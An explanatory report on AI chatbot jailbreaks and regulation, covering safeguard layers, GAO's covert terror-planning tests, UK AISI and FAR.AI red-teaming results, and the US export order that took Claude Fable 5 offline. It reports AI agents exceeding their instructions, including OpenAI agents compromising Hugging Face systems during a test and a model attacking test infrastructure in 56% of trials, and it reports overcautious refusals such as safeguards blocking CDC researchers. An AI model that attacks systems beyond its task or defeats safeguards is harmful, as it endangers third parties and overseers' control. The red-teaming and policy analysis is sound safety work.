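# Jailbreaks of AI chatbots and the law: whether regulators should respond, and what developers could be required to do

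## What a jailbreak is and why fixing one differs from patching software

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, build in safeguards so that their models refuse to help with things such as making a weapon or breaking into a power company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it does what its developer meant it to refuse.

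The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. The German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk traces it to computers and phones whose makers had locked certain functions, above all Apple's devices, which owners altered to install software from outside Apple's store. Jailbreaking a phone mostly affected the owner's own device, but a jailbroken chatbot may produce attack code or weapon instructions that could be used to harm other people. Governments have started to take an interest for that reason. In June 2026 a US export-control order over a reported jailbreak led the developer Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 model offline.

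### The layers of protection

Frontier developers combine several safeguards, an approach engineers call defense in depth. Anthropic lists four layers for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, monitoring and access controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model, describes much the same arrangement. Every layer misses some attacks, and developers hope that no attack gets past all of them.

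Safety training teaches an AI model to refuse harmful requests. A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, which gives it broad abilities and no built-in limits on their use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes what developers do next. They train the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. They also have people, or another AI system that follows written principles, judge which of several answers is better, and they train the model to produce answers that score well. The model then declines most plainly harmful requests. But the Forum concedes that this training changes surface behavior and leaves the underlying capabilities alone, so the model retains whatever it learned about chemistry or hacking.

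Some developers filter their training data to try to keep that knowledge out. But the same biology supports work on both vaccines and dangerous pathogens, and a model can piece together a missing topic from material that looks harmless.

The second layer is the safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Some classifiers check an answer while the model is still producing it and can cut it off partway. The developer decides how strict they are. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a jailbreak that shifts the classifier's assessment only a little still doesn't reach the dangerous material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and users had reasonable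 requests refused.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches every harmful request but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Even a quite accurate classifier mostly inconveniences innocent people, because there are so many more of them.

Account monitoring is slower and covers more than one exchange. In a 2025 document, Anthropic said it runs more powerful classifiers offline to spot possible jailbreaks and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. At some companies, staff review flagged conversations. A developer can then close an account or, in severe cases, go to the police. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk. These measures require records. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using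 Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says this change caused real problems with customers.

The last layer is access limits, which determine who can use a model or its riskier functions. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. People who worry about a jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore fear that a member of the public could get Mythos-level hacking ability from the version meant for everyone.

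Classifiers, monitoring and access limits normally run on the developer's own servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot impose these safeguards on other people's copies, or recall or update those copies. A downloaded model keeps its safety training, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

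### One-off, reproducible, narrow and universal

Chatbots do not give the same answer every time, so a person who uses one for long enough may get a reply that it should have withheld. A single reply of this kind is a failure but not a significant finding. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with frontier developers, Davies (2025) contrasts a single toxic reply with a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information. A jailbreak is reproducible if other people can repeat it with similar success.

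A jailbreak that others can reproduce is more dangerous because the technique can spread, but it is also easier to fix because the developer can confirm the report and test a repair. Scripps News reported that after the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got past the safeguards of four chatbots in 2026, Anthropic asked the agency for more detail so that the company could reproduce the results.

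Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak uses one technique to unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which reaches only into the safety margin and so obtains something that was probably harmless. The company put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in that category, though it had an interest in classifying them as minor.

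Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the word for techniques that work across unrelated subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's usage, a technique that unlocked all of hacking and nothing else would count. A statute that used the term without defining it would invite disputes over its meaning.

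Breadth and reproducibility are separate, since a narrow jailbreak can work every time. Knowing both is not enough to judge how bad a jailbreak is, because the attacker may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Developers have begun to draft severity scores that rely heavily on capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.

Much of the public evidence on how hard jailbreaks are to find comes from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system's safeguards fail. Two government bodies red-team frontier models, often before release: the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But it also found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model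 took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

Davies, who works at UK AISI, adds that protection is uneven within a single product. He reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, and he credits the improvement to engineering work. If he is right, more capable models will not automatically have better safeguards, and how much a developer spends on safeguards matters.

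Defenders have not gained ground steadily. According to CNAS, red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours testing an Anthropic defense in January 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. Three months later, UK AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The systems and testers differed, so the two results do not establish a trend, but they do show that a reassuring result can quickly become outdated.

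### Why a fix is not a patch

When somebody reports a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and run the program again to confirm the repair. The flaw is then gone for everyone who installs the update. Some flaws are harder to fix because they aren't confined to a few lines.

A model's refusals have no single place in the code where a developer can fix them. The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel told Deutschlandfunk that a language model does not follow fixed if-then rules. It also receives both the developer's rules and the user's message as text, and has to weigh one against the other each time. According to CNAS, training gives the model an approximate line between requests to answer and requests to refuse, which the model learns from examples. Better examples make this line more accurate, but no model generalizes perfectly to requests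 unlike those in its training, so the line will be wrong in some places.

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can train the model on examples of it, or train a classifier to recognize it. Both methods again teach by example, so the repair covers a family of similar requests but may miss a reworded version. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers keep finding new failures, and the report describes the result as a game of cat and mouse. Refusing too much is just as familiar a problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers who keep correcting for jailbreaks can end up with a model that refuses legitimate medical questions.

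The repair to Fable 5 had both features. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it said, the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Few software vendors would describe a patch by its success rate and an increase in false alarms. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, thought both versions were very strong. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier will block new ones.

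On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves roughly one request in twelve for the other layers of defense to catch. OpenAI also reruns the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that its defenses still cover them. A fix that worked on one model may not work on the next, because the developer has trained the next one differently.

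A hosted chatbot is in one respect easier to repair than ordinary software, because the developer can update it for every user on its own servers, with nothing to install. But Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to fix. If a law gave developers the same deadline for every jailbreak, they would soon face some they couldn't fix in time.

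In its June statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks in the future. It aims instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to produce, and to catch the successful ones through monitoring.

The company wrote that while contesting a government order, so a reader might discount it. But UK AISI does not sell chatbots, and its testers have jailbroken every system they were given. Bengio and colleagues also find that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful behavior. This does not prove that full resistance is impossible, but on present evidence, a law requiring a model to have no jailbreaks at all would ban every frontier model. A more realistic law could judge developers on how much effort a jailbreak takes and how fast they respond to one.

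### Prompt injection and agents that exceed their instructions

In a jailbreak, the user defeats the safeguards. Two other kinds of failure can cause similar damage, and laws often don't distinguish them from jailbreaks.

Prompt injection is an attack on the user of an AI system. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and they hijack the system when it reads them while working for the user. The risk grows with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering mail or booking travel by themselves. Deutschlandfunk warns that an attacker could turn an agent against its owner, with results ranging from stolen data to wrecked computers. Developers' own reports show that the success rate of these attacks fell between May 2024 and August 2025, but Bengio and colleagues still call it relatively high.

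An agent can also exceed its instructions with no attacker involved, which OpenAI treats as a separate route to harm from malicious use. OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI later simulated the situation, with hard tasks and tempting targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted that infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

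Training a model to refuse bad requests would not have helped much here, because nobody had made a bad request. The relevant protections are training the model to do only what it is authorized to do, and monitoring that can stop it when it does something else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra accordingly reports on jailbreaks, prompt injection and unauthorized actions separately.

The distinction matters for law because it affects who is responsible. In a jailbreak, a user sets out to defeat the safeguards, while in a prompt injection an outsider plants the text. When an agent oversteps unprompted, the only parties to hold responsible may be the companies that built or deployed it. A duty to report incidents could reasonably cover all three cases, but a duty to fix known jailbreaks would not address the last.

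### Two questions for a government

A government that learns of a jailbreak has to decide whether it justifies action. The existence of a jailbreak cannot be enough, because testers find them everywhere. Anthropic made this objection to the Fable 5 order, arguing that the same standard would essentially halt new releases if applied across the industry. The threshold has to depend on some combination of how broadly a jailbreak works, how reliably it can be reproduced and how much capability it adds, and someone has to be able to measure these.

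The other question is what a law could require of developers before or after such a finding. It could make them test models before release, report jailbreaks to the government, fix known ones within a set time or admit outside auditors. It could also let developers choose their own safeguards and make them pay damages when someone is harmed.

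## The GAO's chatbot tests and the argument that repeated failures will bring legislation

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to get four popular chatbots to help them plan a terrorist attack. They did not tell the developers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok resisted at first, but all eventually gave information that an attacker could use. When the GAO released its report in November, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the work, called on Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly.

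Other testers had been reporting similar failures for years. The argument from these findings is that developers have had time to fix the problem voluntarily and their safeguards still fail, so legislators will step in. This argument combines a forecast of what politicians will do with a claim about what they should do, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the other.

### How the GAO ran its tests

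Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security or the economy. The covert test of private products was unusual for GAO, which normally reviews government programs, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Investigators picked the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They tested each platform on only one scenario, randomly assigning two to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

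The investigators used the consumer products then available. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, so the tests came before both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) dates the testing to May. An Associated Press story, WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), dates it only to the spring, during an audit that ran from December 2025 to October 2026.

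GAO needed less than 12 hours with each platform. All four suggested a location for the attack, and three also suggested when to carry it out. GAO labeled the platforms A to D and did not reveal which company made each, so customers cannot tell how badly any one product failed. It also withheld its prompts, which makes the tests harder to copy, but Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings.

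Every platform refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account, but some of these responses came late. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). A late suspension may prevent further misuse, but the user still has any material they have already copied. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a malfunction.

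All four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI ran the investigators' requests through its newer Astra model and said that Astra refused the prompts behind three earlier responses that OpenAI had judged to fall short of its policies. GAO did not verify this result. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it adjusts its moderation to the account, and that it ranks paid American accounts like the ones GAO used as lower risk than free or foreign ones. That policy may make sense for most misuse, but a would-be attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription.

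GAO made no recommendations to Congress. Walsh, the GAO official who explained the work to the press, said the agency's reports usually tell government bodies how to fix their problems, but this one reviewed private platforms. The demand for legislation therefore comes from Hassan, and the auditors did not say which law, if any, would have changed their results.

### Telling usable help from an empty answer

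A chatbot that stops refusing may still not provide anything dangerous. It may give a confidently worded plan that would fail, or repeat what anyone can find in a library. UK AISI measures a jailbreak's success by how often the model complies with harmful requests, and cautions that this does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

The most direct way to check a chatbot's answer is to have experts examine it and, where it is safe, to try it. For laboratory work in biology, UK AISI scores a model's instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. The institute then tested some of the instructions in a real laboratory to see whether the scores were right. GAO took the chatbots' answers to outside experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.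 Its investigators also visited sites.

A map put roads in the wrong place, one plan overlooked high walls, and one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, but GAO still judged the chatbots' plans "largely viable". It did not test every instruction, and it changed some of its checks for safety reasons. It also did not claim that an attack would have succeeded, since that depends on many things a chatbot does not supply.

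The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. GAO referred the company to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. The complaint and the reply can both be correct. If trained investigators filled gaps in the answers, the tests are better evidence of what a competent planner could get from a chatbot than of what a novice could.

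Anthropic pointed out that GAO did not compare its results with what the same investigators could have found without a chatbot, so nobody can say how much the chatbots added. This is probably the most important gap in the tests. GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but said measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its work. It also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support ranking the platforms.

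UK AISI has made such a comparison. It asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were about 4.7 times as high in the group with the models, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8. Writing instructions is much easier than carrying them out, and the study measured the models' help rather than the effect of a jailbreak. But the result weakens the claim that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find. The GAO's work has no equivalent figure for bombs or the electrical grid.

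UK AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This result gives little support to the hope that jailbreaking a model makes its answers worse.

Serious harm usually takes many steps, which gives developers some hope that jailbreaks will be of limited use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, argues that a hacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges to get much out of a model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the work would become slow and expensive, so OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about narrow ones. This reasoning seems sound for complicated cyberattacks, but the GAO's tests show that persistence can work. The investigators sent one company's chatbot more than 300 prompts. By the company's count, a third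 of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user toward something less harmful. Walsh remarked that this almost showed off the safeguards, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

The tests are good evidence that a persistent person could get real planning help from ordinary consumer chatbots in spring 2026, but weak evidence of how much more dangerous that help made the person.

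### A long series of similar findings

GAO had already concluded in a short briefing, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (December 2025), that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, and its covert tests provided an example. By then, UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years. It had not tested the safeguards of all of them, but it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it did test.

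UK AISI measured the 40-fold difference in effort between two models in tests of biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the older model in 10 minutes, because a technique that was already public still worked on it. The newer model took more than 7 hours, and the tester had to invent a new technique. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Testers kept finding jailbreaks in later models. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security company Penligent interprets OpenAI's documents to mean that UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in the GPT-5.6 family, whose flagship is GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It spent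 more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for them automatically before and around the launch.

Testers outside government have reported similar results. In November 2025 researchers in Italy said that a single technique had succeeded in an average of 62% of attempts across 25 models. The Next Web reports that Cisco, a networking company, tested whether 15 models from five developers would help with biological weapons, and succeeded in getting help between 8% and 88% of the time. In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN found that eight of ten popular chatbots helped users posing as 13-year-olds plan violent attacks. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in almost every exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026).

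Adding these results together would be a mistake, because the testers asked for different things, used different techniques and had different standards for success. A model that answers a supposed teenager without resistance has a different problem from one that an expert needs seven hours to jailbreak. UK AISI likewise found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

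The most informative of these studies may be one in which half the models withstood the attacks. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI reported testing four leading models under identical conditions. It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model in five areas of danger, ranging from biological weapons to hacking. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

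| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol does not contradict UK AISI's result. FAR.AI deliberately used a basic set of known attacks, and a model that withstands all of them may still fail against new ones that UK AISI's experts can devise. FAR.AI therefore describes its test as a floor, and it published a minimum standard to go with it.

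### Will repeated failures bring legislation?

In the US Congress, repeated findings have so far led mostly to requests for more findings, which suggests that they don't reliably lead to laws.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the organization Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The government never published the report, so the findings put little pressure on legislators. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The administration's AI plan later called for the same kind of testing.

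The House of Representatives went a little further in November 2025, when it passed a bill by Representative August Pfluger that would make the Department of Homeland Security assess each year how terrorist groups might use generative AI. The Senate had not voted on it by March 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). By then Pfluger was asking GAO for another review because he considered the threats poorly understood, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). His bill would require nothing of the companies that build chatbots.

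House members also attended a briefing in April 2026 on what terrorists could get from AI tools. A news article on the House Homeland Security Committee's website reports that Congress was moving slowly while states raced to pass their own AI safety rules. President Trump was urging Congress to override those state laws. The same article reports that Florida's attorney general had expanded an investigation of OpenAI after a deadly shooting at Florida State University, because the suspect had allegedly discussed plans for an attack with ChatGPT. A death may move officials more than test results do.

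The order that took Fable 5 offline also fits the prediction poorly. The executive branch issued it under existing powers, in response to one reported jailbreak. In Canada, the government had already proposed a bill when researchers at McGill University audited chatbots against its categories of harm.

Political changes may now make the prediction more likely to come true. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress for the term that begins in January 2027, and Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee. She has promised to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks, and she is considering a requirement for stricter safety testing. But a committee chair can schedule a hearing without the votes to pass a law, and a president who wants fewer state rules may not sign a demanding federal one. More hearings look very likely. A federal statute on chatbot safeguards looks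 possible, but the record so far gives little reason to think that another round of failed tests would be decisive.

### Should they?

Repeated failures support a law less than they seem to. Anthropic and OpenAI already concede that their models can be jailbroken, so another demonstration would only confirm what nobody disputes. If every model fails, including those whose developers have worked hardest to prevent jailbreaks, perhaps no law could prevent failure. Repeated jailbreaks are as consistent with a problem that nobody knows how to solve as they are with negligence.

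The differences between companies make a better case for legislation. FAR.AI broke two of the four models it tested with techniques that were already public, and the other two withstood all of them. Much better protection was therefore technically possible in July 2026, and some developers had not put it in place. UK AISI's emphasis on engineering effort supports this conclusion, and the institute adds that companies choose which of their products get the best defenses. Voluntary effort has worked at some companies but not at others. A legal minimum would be aimed at the weakest popular products, which largely determine what the public can get because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another.

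Supporters of voluntary measures could answer that public rankings will shame the weaker companies into catching up, and SpaceXAI says it has since improved every layer of Grok's protection. It is too early to know whether rankings will have that effect, but repeating FAR.AI's test on the companies' next models would be better evidence than the companies' assurances.

A second argument against legislation is that attacks now take more effort, which shows that the present approach is working. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release on UK AISI's findings, cites the 40-fold increase and describes "huge strides". The improvement is real, and critics who mention only that every system failed leave it out. But UK AISI found much less progress outside biology and for open-weight models. The effort required also matters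 less once somebody has found a universal jailbreak and shared it, because the next person does not have to repeat the search, which is how a tester could break the older of UK AISI's two models in 10 minutes.

Meanwhile, the models are becoming more capable. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). UK AISI ran the test without the usual safeguards and with no human defenders on the simulated network, so it doesn't measure how hard Astra is to jailbreak. It does suggest that a successful jailbreak would be more useful to an attacker than it was a year earlier. If safeguards take 40 times the effort to break but the models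 behind them are far more dangerous, the public may be no safer.

UK AISI makes a more modest case for safeguards than either side does. It expects dangerous abilities to become cheap and widely available eventually, because the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay this and give society time to prepare. On this view, a law would be worthwhile if it lengthened the delay, even if jailbreaks continued.

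The most serious objection for legislators to consider is that a frightening demonstration can lead them to the wrong remedy. Making chatbots refuse more questions about chemistry and electricity is the obvious response to a test about bombs and power lines, but it would mainly block people with good reasons to ask. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI says that its safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as before. The safeguards also interfered with harmless work, so the company had to give users an easy way to send blocked requests to a weaker model.

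Restrictions can also send users elsewhere. In August 2026, a group of Democratic senators warned that the administration's unpredictable handling of American models was making Chinese open-weight models more attractive to businesses (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Safeguards are easiest to remove from open-weight models. The best remedy may also have little to do with chatbots. Homeland Security News Wire calls a chatbot's refusal a weak first lock and argues that the danger depends on the other defenses behind it, most of which are unfinished. Spending on substation protection, for example, would help against attackers who never use AI.

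These are good reasons to choose a remedy carefully, but they do not show that every remedy would be bad. Hassan has called for stronger safeguards before release, regular updates and reports to the police about illegal activity. A police report might have helped in a case like the GAO's, where at least one company noticed something suspicious but acted only after the investigators had finished. But reporting would not make the model harder to jailbreak, and it would mean closer surveillance of other users' conversations. Mandatory testing would intrude less on users, and it could supply the comparison with ordinary internet searches that the GAO left out. It would also need a pass mark that some models can meet. Two of the four models FAR.AI tested would have passed a test limited to publicly known techniques.

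## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Five months before GAO published its findings, the US government acted on a single jailbreak. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export-control law, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Amazon had told officials that its researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, and the controls lasted 18 days. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

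Officials and the company disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and what the government had asked for. No statute settled either point, because Congress had never defined when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify stopping a model.

### From release to restored access

Anthropic had worried national security officials before Fable 5 existed. In April it gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix flaws in their software before hackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the program, Project Glasswing, then grew to include some 40 more US companies. Officials later approved a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas. Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

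A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls over the matter, while Anthropic's side said no threat had been necessary. Either way, the episode damaged trust. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

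Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. A person close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection.

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within days and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so the same day and stressed that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

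On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic described the day differently, saying the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained national security threat. The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

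Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick wrote a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore that model to a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5's users regained access on July 1.

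Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so it is a little surprising that it returned first. For the same reason, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would not by itself explain why the government restricted Mythos 5 at all. Officials seem to have been worried about who could reach the underlying model by any route, and they were more willing to allow its strongest version for known customers than a version with more safeguards for the public.

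### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice requiring one company to get a license for exports that might otherwise not require one. Anthropic had to apply for a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard based on a copy of the letter.

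The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which counts giving them controlled technology as exporting it, even if they never leave the country. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office would have needed a license to use the company's own model, as would a German student in Boston with an ordinary subscription.

The letter left Americans free to use Fable 5, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. To be sure of complying, the company had to disconnect everyone, including US citizens. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software also lost access.

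This rule matched the danger poorly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner. Read literally, the letter would have let every US citizen keep using a model whose safeguards officials believed were broken. Domestic attackers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some basis,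 but it finds Commerce's use of these powers new in several respects.

Earlier AI policy had concerned a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or its source code. A person who obtains the weights has the model and can run it anywhere. Someone who chats with Fable 5 only sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back. The Commerce Department's export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

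Another difficulty was that the statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. The rule on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the letter applied the same license requirement to every foreign person in the world, whether a French hospital or a Russian spy agency.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He argued that Commerce was using powers that Congress had never designed for publicly available AI systems. The order could also raise a free speech problem, since US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order for exceeding the government's authority. Lutnick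 may have left the court with nothing to strike down when he withdrew the controls. If so, the order's legality will remain unsettled until Commerce tries something similar.

### The process the order lacked

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a list of questions. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), took no position on whether Fable 5 was dangerous. The members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology, and, if not, what allowed it to skip those steps.

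The members also asked to see the technical evaluations behind the decision. They wanted to know who had carried them out and whether anyone had tested competing models against the same standard. They asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether officials showed the company the facts, and whether it was given a chance to fix the problem. Finally, they asked who could restore access and by what criteria.

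It is unusual to have to ask a government these things about an order already in force. Anthropic said the June 12 letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and Bloomberg also found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. The letter did refer to a general danger. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Reuters reported that Lutnick cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. But almost any powerful model carries this risk, and citing it did not show Anthropic what to repair.

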